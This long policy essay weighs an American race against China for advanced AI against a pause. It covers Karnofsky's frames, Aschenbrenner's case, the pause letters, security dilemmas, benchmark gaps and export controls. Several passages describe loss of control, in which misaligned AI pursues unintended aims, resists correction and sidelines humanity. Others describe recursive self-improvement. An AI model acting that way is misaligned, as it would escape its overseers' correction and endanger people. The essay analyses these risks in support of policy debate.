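# Racing China or pausing AI: second-order consequences and how to choose between the two policies

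## How can the same premise support both racing China and pausing?

Racing means developing advanced AI as fast as possible to reach a given capability before a rival state, which in American debate is nearly always China. A pause halts the development of more capable models, either for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions. One country can pause alone, or several can agree to pause together. Pacing is a middle course in which development continues at a deliberately limited speed so that safety work can keep up.

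By the autumn of 2026, senior American politicians had joined the disagreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on the AI industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had echoed him. On 15 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, responded that there could be no moratorium on AI without losing the competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke after the executives' calls, saying that AI labs should answer for what they create but that the country had to stay ahead. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who saw hardly any difference between the two American camps because they believed both want to contain China. A month later Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, described an odd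 situation in which the leaders of the major developers were asking for a slowdown and regulation, while Congress and the president were far from agreeing on what government should do.

All these people have roughly the same technology in mind. Compute is the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would match capable humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. At some point there could be a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop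 them.

Both policies rest on the premise that advanced AI will be extremely powerful, and probably soon. Someone who expects AI to be an ordinary product, such as a better search engine, has only commercial reasons to race and little reason to pause. Either policy seems worth its drawbacks only if AI will be far more powerful than that. The choice between them depends on whether one thinks the danger comes from the wrong government having the technology or from the technology itself and the hurry in which people build it.

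### Who gets there, and how

Holden Karnofsky set out these two views in a 2021 essay on his blog Cold Takes, *How to make the best of the most important century?* Both concern a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", in effect AI that could do the work of researchers. In his "competition" frame, what matters is which governments and companies benefit first, and whether they are likely to use their position to entrench one group's power. In his "caution" frame, what matters is how the technology arrives, and how fast.

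The caution frame rests on a ranking of outcomes. Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI as the worst, meaning systems that pursue their own objectives and sideline humanity or wipe it out. The next worst is a world where people have kept control of their AI but rival countries use it to outpace or fight each other. It would be better if states negotiated before that point. The best outcome would be enough coordination to put off every irreversible step, so that people could work out together what future they want. Karnofsky allowed exceptions, such as a world in which power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering, which might be worse than misaligned AI. Anyone who accepts this ranking has reason to build trust between the major powers and discourage heavy investment in AI research, while anyone who worries mainly about who leads has reason to do nearly the reverse.

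Karnofsky feared that people would overrate the competition frame for psychological reasons. He thought that helping good guys beat bad guys stirs people more than averting an impersonal accident, and that people tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured country's AI is also more lucrative and exciting than most work on caution. And because misaligned AI sounds like science fiction, the threat of a hostile country pulling ahead feels more real. Karnofsky offered no data for these guesses, and they could all be true without making the competition frame wrong. He put serious weight on both the competition and caution frames. He thought much depended on how hard it would be to build AI that does not acquire harmful aims, and he found no consensus on that question. An informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk produced estimates of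 the danger ranging from below 5% to above 95%.

He also remarked in passing that either frame can support actions usually associated with the other. Someone motivated only by caution might want to move fast now, so that one country builds a long enough lead to go slowly later. (A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability.) Conversely, Robert Wright argued in Nonzero's 2023 *Fear not the Chinese bots* that "Because China", the stock reply to calls for AI regulation, was a reason to slow down. He thought a Chinese conquest of America very improbable, and Chinese strangulation of the American economy not very plausible. But he found it plausible that fast and loosely governed AI would throw American society into disorder while China, with its stricter rules, stayed stable. In that case, someone who cared only about beating China would want Washington to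 regulate. Wright's evidence was thin, mostly political polarisation on social media and job losses that had yet to happen.

### The arguments as their advocates made them

The fullest case for racing is "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. He starts with the Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology some twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred-hour ground war. The war killed 292 people on the coalition side and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI might give as great a military advantage as the coalition had. If AI research itself accelerated sharply, a lead of a few months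 might be enough. He thought the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces before it fired.

Aschenbrenner conceded that Chinese labs were behind in 2024 but saw a clear way for them to catch up. He argued that China could make adequate chips and that in ten years it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the entire United States has. He also thought American labs guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal their algorithms or finished models. He feared that a dictator with superintelligence could then hold power permanently, because obedient machines could staff the police and army and remove the threat of coups and uprisings that earlier dictators faced.

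Aschenbrenner argued that safety was a reason for speed. With a two-month lead, the United States would have no room to slow down when the work became dangerous, but with a two-year lead it could stop for six months at a critical moment or turn much of its compute over to safety research. Karnofsky had described the same reasoning, in which moving fast now makes caution possible later. Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty was "fanciful" because governments that took the risk seriously would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. He wanted the United States to wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous weapons.

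Aschenbrenner's record as a forecaster is mixed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed the predictions he had attached dates to and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. One political prediction, included in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's (2024) summary of the essay, was that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

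Within months, such a project was requested by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published on 19 November, is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Much of this is what other people call superintelligence. For this program, it recommended multiyear contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, plus a "DX rating", a Defense Department label that gives a project national priority for supplies. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. Axios' *US China commission pushes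 race to AGI* (2025) described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China, and little intention in Congress or the Trump administration to regulate AI.

A year later, a new federal body for economic statecraft had replaced the AGI programme as the Commission's leading proposal, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The Commission's AI proposals in November 2026 were mostly defensive, as summarised in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The commissioners wanted independent security assessments before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. They also wanted exporters of advanced AI chips to show that sales to China would not reduce American supply.

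The case for pausing first reached a wide public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risk. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, strict enough to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Decoder listed Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the early signatories, whose number later reached 31,810.

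Six months looks short for that amount of work. The signatories wrote "at least", but they set a loose condition for starting again, which was confidence that the effects of powerful systems would be positive and the risks manageable. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, sets no time limit. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can go ahead "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the institute's definition of superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. It also lists supporters, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. More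 than 134,000 people have since signed.

Russell, who signed both texts, said the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That seems a generous reading, because a prohibition that lifts only on scientific consensus could last a very long time if specialists' estimates of the danger run from under 5% to over 95%. But it would still allow all AI short of superintelligence, including the medical and scientific tools that many signatories said they wanted. The Statement does not mention China and includes no means of enforcement.

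### What each side has to assume

The argument for racing is usually presented as a single claim that AI will be decisive, so America must have it first. The 2025 essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis, breaks that claim into parts. The central concept is decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014 for superiority great enough to let one actor achieve "complete world domination".

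It is one thing, Mateusz observed, to hold that some possible AI could give a superpower this kind of advantage, and another to hold that it would be good for the United States to be the one that gets it. Whether the United States can build such AI in present circumstances, soon enough to justify the investment, is a separate claim again. And even someone who accepts all of that might doubt that racing is still America's best bet once its rivals have reacted. People mostly argue about the last of these and take the rest for granted. With the question of control added, since an AI that its makers cannot steer gives them no advantage, the case for racing needs at least these premises:

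1. AI can give one state a decisive strategic advantage, and AI of that kind is near.
2. China will pursue it whatever the United States does.
3. How fast the United States moves changes who gets there first.
4. The winner keeps control of the AI and uses the advantage well.

Any of these premises could fail while the others hold. If China can steal each American advance soon after it appears, as Aschenbrenner feared, then moving faster doesn't change who wins. It only gives China better technology to steal, so the money should go into security before data centres. Aschenbrenner said as much himself and wanted the labs secured urgently. The premise about China has problems too. Mateusz cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who pointed out that the Commission had offered no evidence that the Chinese government intended to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

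Suppose someone gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The probability that all four are true is then about 41%. That doesn't refute the argument, because a policy can be worth pursuing at even lower odds when the stakes are high enough. But 41% is much lower than the confidence people tend to express when they say that America has no choice.

A more modest case for racing doesn't depend on a decisive advantage. Prasad and Welch's *AI Race*, a reply to the 2023 letter, distinguishes definite from indefinite races. In a definite race, whoever finishes first wins for good. An indefinite race has no finish line, so a competitor can make up lost ground, and what matters is never being behind at a dangerous moment. Their example is the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, in which either side could always answer a new battleship with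 two more. They considered AI an indefinite race and concluded that the United States should stay ahead of China throughout, because AI feeds economic growth and economic size has tended to decide long wars. This argument is easier to believe, but it gives weaker support for racing. If lost ground is recoverable, a short delay is not fatal in itself, and it is harder to justify accepting a serious chance of disaster just to avoid a delay.

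The case for pausing has its own list:

1. At the present speed, the risk of catastrophe is high.
2. Extra time lowers that risk.
3. Rivals stop too, or cannot exploit the gap if they carry on.
4. The delay costs less than the reduction in risk is worth.

Extra time helps only if people use it for work they can do without building the most capable models, which is presumably why the 2023 signatories went into such detail about protocols and audits. If advanced AI would speed up medicine or make people richer, a pause would also delay those benefits for everyone, including people who won't live to see it end.

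A person can reject both lists. Someone who thinks the risk is low and the military advantage modest has no need for either policy. Someone who thinks the risk is high and China can't be stopped has good reason to dislike both, and may consider pacing instead, which was roughly Amodei's position in September 2026.

### When other people respond

The premises so far mix first-order and second-order consequences. A first-order consequence is the direct effect of a policy if no one else changes their behavior. A second-order consequence arises because other people, firms or states respond to that effect, or because it spreads further. Either policy can look sound on its first-order consequences but turn out badly once others respond.

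Suppose Congress had done what the Commission asked in 2024 and funded a crash programme to build AGI. The first-order effect is that America gets there sooner and is more likely to win. Now suppose that Chinese leaders, who until then had mostly wanted AI for particular uses in industry and government, look at the programme and conclude that the United States is seeking domination. They would hardly need spies for this. The original Manhattan Project was secret, as Mateusz notes, while the Commission's report is on the internet. So they start a crash programme of their own. The United States now has a rival in a contest that it previously had to itself, and less time to be careful. This is a security dilemma: steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and prompt it to respond in kind. Mateusz's historical parallel is the Soviet nuclear arsenal, which followed the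 American one. (Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and derive a danger of war from the racers' own assumptions.)

The conclusion in this example depends on whether China was already racing. If it was, most of what an American programme provokes would have happened anyway, and the first-order conclusion still holds. Mateusz judged that, as of early 2025, China did not seem particularly eager to race for a decisive advantage.

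Prasad and Welch give the corresponding example for a pause. American labs stop training more dangerous systems for a while, and the risk from AI falls, but China draws level. If China's leaders believe that the parity is temporary, they may feel that they have to act on Taiwan now or lose the chance, so a pause meant to avoid one catastrophe could bring another closer. Prasad and Welch call this pressure "temporal claustrophobia", a phrase from Nick Mulder of Cornell University. One of Mulder's cases is Japan in late 1941, whose leaders thought they were running out of time to act and attacked the United States.

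In this scenario, a short pause is worse than a long one, because a known end date gives Beijing a deadline, while an open-ended halt gives it no reason to hurry. The scenario also requires a few months of parity in AI to turn quickly into usable military strength. Prasad and Welch don't establish this, and it fits poorly with their own account of the Second World War as a contest of industrial bases. A pause could also backfire if developers keep accumulating chips and ideas while they wait. That would create an overhang, unused potential that allows a sudden jump in capability when the restriction ends.

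### Pausing alone or pausing together

The Taiwan scenario also depends on a unilateral pause, in which the United States stops and China does not. In a mutual pause, both stop and their relative position stays about the same.

Public argument often confuses a unilateral pause with one that includes China. The 2023 letter asked for a pause that would include all key actors. That same spring, a Microsoft executive quoted by Wright said the United States could not slow down because Chinese institutions would not do so "simply because we decided we'd like to move more slowly". Johnson's remark of September 2026 also assumes a unilateral pause, since a moratorium would lose America its edge over China only if China stayed out of it. Scott Alexander satirises this confusion in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, in which a supporter repeatedly proposes negotiations with China and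 an opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause on its own. The supporter protests that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and statements from the best-known advocates bear this out. The activist group PauseAI asks for a treaty that China signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the most prominent advocate, writes that the aim is not for any one country to stop research and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at a recent round of protests, sets out a sequence in which company leaders commit conditionally, then the United States and China do, then everyone else. On 6 December 2026 Amodei also backed a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He rated the chances of China joining as "very low", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026),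 but thought it worth trying.

The critics have some excuse. Krueger says he concentrates on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down, and a campaign that pressures one government might succeed only with that government. There are also serious objections to a mutual pause, which Alexander's supporter wants to discuss. China might refuse, or sign and then cheat. Verification, or checking that each party keeps the agreement, would have to work inside both Chinese and American data centres.

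Aschenbrenner's objection was to a treaty, not to a lone American halt. He compared AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so that neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, one side could win everything with a hidden programme, and each would know that the other could do this. The objection is only as strong as the claim that a few months' lead is decisive. If AI is an indefinite race, as Prasad and Welch think, the others can later catch up with a country that cheats, and a treaty has much more room for error.

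The case for a mutual pause also conflicts with the racing argument's second premise, that China will pursue a decisive advantage whatever the United States does. Advocates of racing have to accept that premise, while advocates of a treaty have to believe that Beijing's conduct depends at least partly on what Washington offers. Neither side can settle this disagreement from its own premises, without knowing what the Chinese government wants from AI and how close Chinese developers are to achieving it.

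## How far behind is China, and is it racing for the same thing?

In late 2026 the best public American models were probably seven to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Estimates during the year ranged from about two to nine months, mostly because people measured different things.

### The gap between public models

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, combines many tests of AI models into one index. On 8 December, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was 4 points. Some of the increase comes from the latest version of the index, which gives more weight to complex tasks and non-public questions and so exposed Chinese models' weaknesses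 in scientific research and software engineering. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

In the summer China had seemed to be catching up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Analysts cited in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought the model was so large that it could narrow the gap within "weeks". Qi cited 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and in October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) gave about 3%, "the lowest on record".

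Estimates of China's lag can differ even for a single model. In April the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American government's standards agency, NIST, tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own figures showed it to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

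CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. It gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

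That average conceals large differences between tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

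DeepSeek trails by about 4 points on average in the first three tests and by about 35 in the last three. When two models both score close to 100%, their scores can hide a large difference in ability. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests, but this is harder with PortBench and the ARC questions because outsiders have little or no access to them. The blog post *The best Chinese LLMs offer* suggests that Chinese models may cope less well with unfamiliar tasks in general. The measured gap is therefore a few per cent when averaged over mostly public benchmarks, but large on fresh, difficult tasks.

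CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that favoured American models. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on chips and so has some interest in the answer. But Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, found much the same with its own index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

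Kimi K3 followed the same pattern. It came out a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its benchmark results suggested that it had caught up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) acknowledges those results but argues that it had not. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then tested K3's hacking ability. One benchmark in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) gives a model a software vulnerability and checks whether it can build a working attack. K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That difference matters more than a near-tie in mathematics to anyone worried about military uses.

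China leads among open-weight models. The strongest American models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's own service. Chinese models also had a reputation for being cheap, and in CAISI's test, V4 cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. By December that advantage had weakened. Huxiu gives an average cost per task of $5.08 for GLM-5.4, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and $1.01 for OpenAI's higher-scoring GPT-6.2 Sol.

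### Why eight months may not mean eight months

How far a lag in months puts a developer behind in capability depends on how fast the frontier is moving. scaling01 estimates that the length of software task an AI model can handle doubles about every four months. At that rate, a developer eight months behind has models that can handle tasks a quarter as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean tasks one-sixteenth as long. The gap in test scores can therefore widen even if the lag stays at eight months.

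All these estimates also compare models that the public can use, and the leading American labs have stronger ones that they have not released. Suppose an American lab releases a model six months after finishing it, while its Chinese rival releases one after two months. A public gap of eight months would then be a real gap of twelve. The real gap could instead be smaller than the public one if a Chinese lab or the Chinese army were holding back a model better than any on the public rankings. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American labs against a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers, so a surprise from somewhere in that group is more likely than a surprise from any particular developer.

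### Chips, power, people and factories

The American lead is far larger in compute than in models. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an Epoch AI article, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in one year than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American lab has compute equivalent to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's supply. Labs with less compute can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers.

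The American lead is only about eight months, despite a tenfold or thirtyfold advantage, because followers save a great deal of effort by knowing what works and because shortage has pushed Chinese labs to use their chips more efficiently. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. It argued that this would matter less than total compute, which determines how widely a country can put AI to work. The prediction overestimated China's progress. The argument about compute still seems right, and it matters more if AI systems take over AI research, since the number of automated researchers a lab can run depends on its chips.

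China's weakness is in making those chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese producer, could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Nvidia sells millions, but it only designs them in California and has most of them made in Taiwan. America's lead in chips is therefore largely due to its better access to Taiwanese factories.

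China has a large advantage in electricity. It generated roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice the American total, and it builds new power stations much faster. Electricity does little for AI without chips, but if Chinese factories ever produce good chips in quantity, China will have less trouble than America powering them.

How far behind China is on talent depends on whether researchers are counted by where they come from or where they work. The research group MacroPolo examined authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 47% of the top tier had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. American institutions employed 42% of that tier and Chinese institutions 28%. These figures are old, and the American share of employment depends on foreign researchers continuing to come and stay.

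Robots are the easiest part of industrial adoption to count. The International Federation of Robotics recorded about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States. Many of these machines contain little AI, so the count is a better measure of Chinese factories' readiness for automation than of their AI use. Huxiu, though pessimistic about the rankings, says Chinese companies lead in industrial and consumer applications.

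Which of these measures matters most depends on the kind of race. If one burst of recursive self-improvement will decide it, compute and unreleased models matter most, and America is well ahead. In the long economic contest that Prasad and Welch described, electricity and factories matter more, and China is stronger there.

### What the export controls do

Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required a licence to sell AI chips above certain performance levels to China. The rules also cover chips from foreign factories that use American tools or software, which nearly all advanced factories do. Other rules restrict sales of the machines that make chips. The Netherlands matters most for these machines because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China.

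The US has changed its limits on chip exports to China several times. Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers that just met the 2022 rules, and Washington banned those in 2023. Nvidia then made an even weaker chip, the H20, which the Trump administration blocked in April 2025 and allowed again that summer. In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that this loosening suggests even the American government has not consistently behaved as though it were in a race.

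Export controls have clearly hurt Chinese labs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not a shortage of money, and Ahmed lists the controls among the reasons Chinese labs are slipping. It is much harder to establish how many months the controls have added to China's lag. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the controls began, so its seven-month average lag can't be compared with an earlier period. Smuggling also makes the effect harder to measure, because some Chinese labs train on chips that American law forbids them to have.

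The second-order objection is that an export ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won in open competition. Huawei's chips were worse than Nvidia's and came with less mature software, so a Chinese lab free to choose would have bought from Nvidia. Under a ban, it buys from Huawei, reports the faults and helps to fix them. Beijing has also steered companies away from Nvidia. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip that American rules still allowed.

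Some of this would have happened without the controls. China set up its main state fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, and made self-sufficiency a national goal in 2015. The controls probably made this policy more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers more customers. Chinese factories still lack ASML's best machines, which money and determination alone cannot quickly replace.

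Whether the controls do more good than harm depends on when powerful AI arrives. They hurt China most in the first few years, while domestic chips are scarce, and any boost they give its chip industry comes later. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2029 can accept a stronger Huawei in 2035 in exchange for slowing China now. The risk that the controls are building up a competitor is more worrying if the contest is likely to last decades.

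### What does China want from AI?

China's published state plans are mostly about using AI. The 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public services and government. Its targets are for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the race within a few years would be unlikely to make these its headline targets. Xi Jinping also stressed practical applications in a speech to the Politburo about AI in April 2025.

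In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the standard Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence". The city of Beijing announced measures to promote it the following month. But the phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, so these documents may be less ambitious than they sound in English.

Some Chinese companies state their goals much more clearly. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. At a conference in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, treated AGI as a step toward superintelligence and presented a roadmap with three stages: AI that learns from people, AI that acts on their behalf, and AI that improves itself and surpasses them. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more.

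This is strong evidence of Alibaba's stated aims but weaker evidence of China's. Wu was selling cloud services at the time, and the money also pays for ordinary data centres. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together invested several times as much in 2025 alone. According to TheWhiteBox's *US China war guide for 2026 part two*, the head of development for Alibaba's Qwen models put the odds of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at no more than 20%.

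In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues, writing about the dangers of a race, concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. In public, at least, China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence before America. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who traces the claim that China is racing for lasting dominance almost entirely to people and companies associated with the United States. Technology firms do much of the lobbying, and they benefit if Washington believes the claim.

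A story can be true whatever its source, and public statements would reveal little about a secret programme. Open-weight releases are better evidence of what the government believes. If it thought China's best models would soon decide the balance of power, it would probably not let companies give them to rivals. But the releases also have a commercial explanation, since developers who are behind often give products away to win users. Nor is every model released, as Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025.

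Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News article on Chinese talk of superintelligence as contrary evidence. The best case against them starts from evidence like this. Leading Chinese companies openly want superintelligence, and they are close enough to the frontier to shift quickly if the government decided to back them. Beijing could therefore join a race it hadn't planned. The word "yet" in Rendall and colleagues' conclusion allows for this possibility, and they also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

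### How China received the call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei appealed for a slower pace and also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Chinese commentators paid at least as much attention to the proposed restrictions as to the appeal for a slower pace. The experts Qi quoted in Global Times saw both as parts of one effort to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, thought American companies were nervous about Chinese progress and wanted "others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI an excuse for firms whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

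Neither man is an official or a specialist in AI safety, and Global Times is a combative state newspaper, so their remarks are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would accept in private. But they had a point about the proposal. From Beijing, a plan in which America slows down a little while cutting off China's chips looks much like a plan to stay ahead. The export controls may give America time to slow down safely, but they have the second-order effect of making an invitation to slow down together harder for China to believe.

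The official response was milder. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called on all parties to promote open and inclusive AI development. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy for trade and economic cooperation, criticised American zero-sum thinking but said the major economies needed to coordinate. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that both governments had expressed concern about the technology's risks. China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, but that is a much smaller commitment than limiting its own developers.

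### Would China race whatever America did?

The argument for racing holds only if China wants superintelligence and would pursue it just as hard if the United States slowed down. The second condition is untested because the United States has not slowed down.

American labs have been moving very fast since 2023, and a congressional commission publicly asked for a crash programme in 2024. If Rendall and colleagues are right, China had still not begun to race by October 2026. That is evidence against the claim that China is already committed to a race. It is also some evidence against the fear that American haste quickly provokes China into racing, unless Beijing lacks the chips to respond or has hidden its response.

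Proof that Beijing was diverting scarce chips from ordinary applications to one or two labs to train frontier models would support the premise, especially if the plans predated the American push. So would Chinese labs continuing to increase their training compute through a real American slowdown. If China refused to discuss mutual limits even in return for something it badly wants, such as relief from the chip controls, that would also be strong evidence.

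The premise that China is racing for AGI would be doubtful if Chinese spending on frontier training levelled off when American spending did, if Beijing accepted limits that hurt its own companies, or if internal documents treated AGI as one more industrial technology. Other signs are easy to read too much into. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, which could reflect preparation for a race or an ordinary fear of losing staff and secrets.

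China might not be able to keep up its pace alone, even if it were determined to race. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, propose asking what the gap would be if America slowed. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part obtained from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, distillation and help from American models. If the second part is large, an American slowdown would slow China too. mtslive, in *America First*, thinks Kimi K3 definitely borrowed something from American models, but also credits Chinese labs with techniques that American labs have since adopted. The relative size of the two parts is unknown, but observing Chinese progress after an effective crackdown on distillation would help measure it without America having to slow down first.

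## Would getting there first give a lasting advantage?

A seven-month lead in AI models doesn't let the United States dominate China today. The argument that it could do so later starts with the leader using its AI to speed up AI research. Its models then improve faster, so a lead of the same length means a much larger gap in capability. While the gap lasts, the leader uses it to gain military or economic superiority that nobody else can match. The leader has a decisive strategic advantage only once it has that superiority, so the plan fails if rivals copy the AI first.

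### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI development at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, studied the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It examined internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR's team was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

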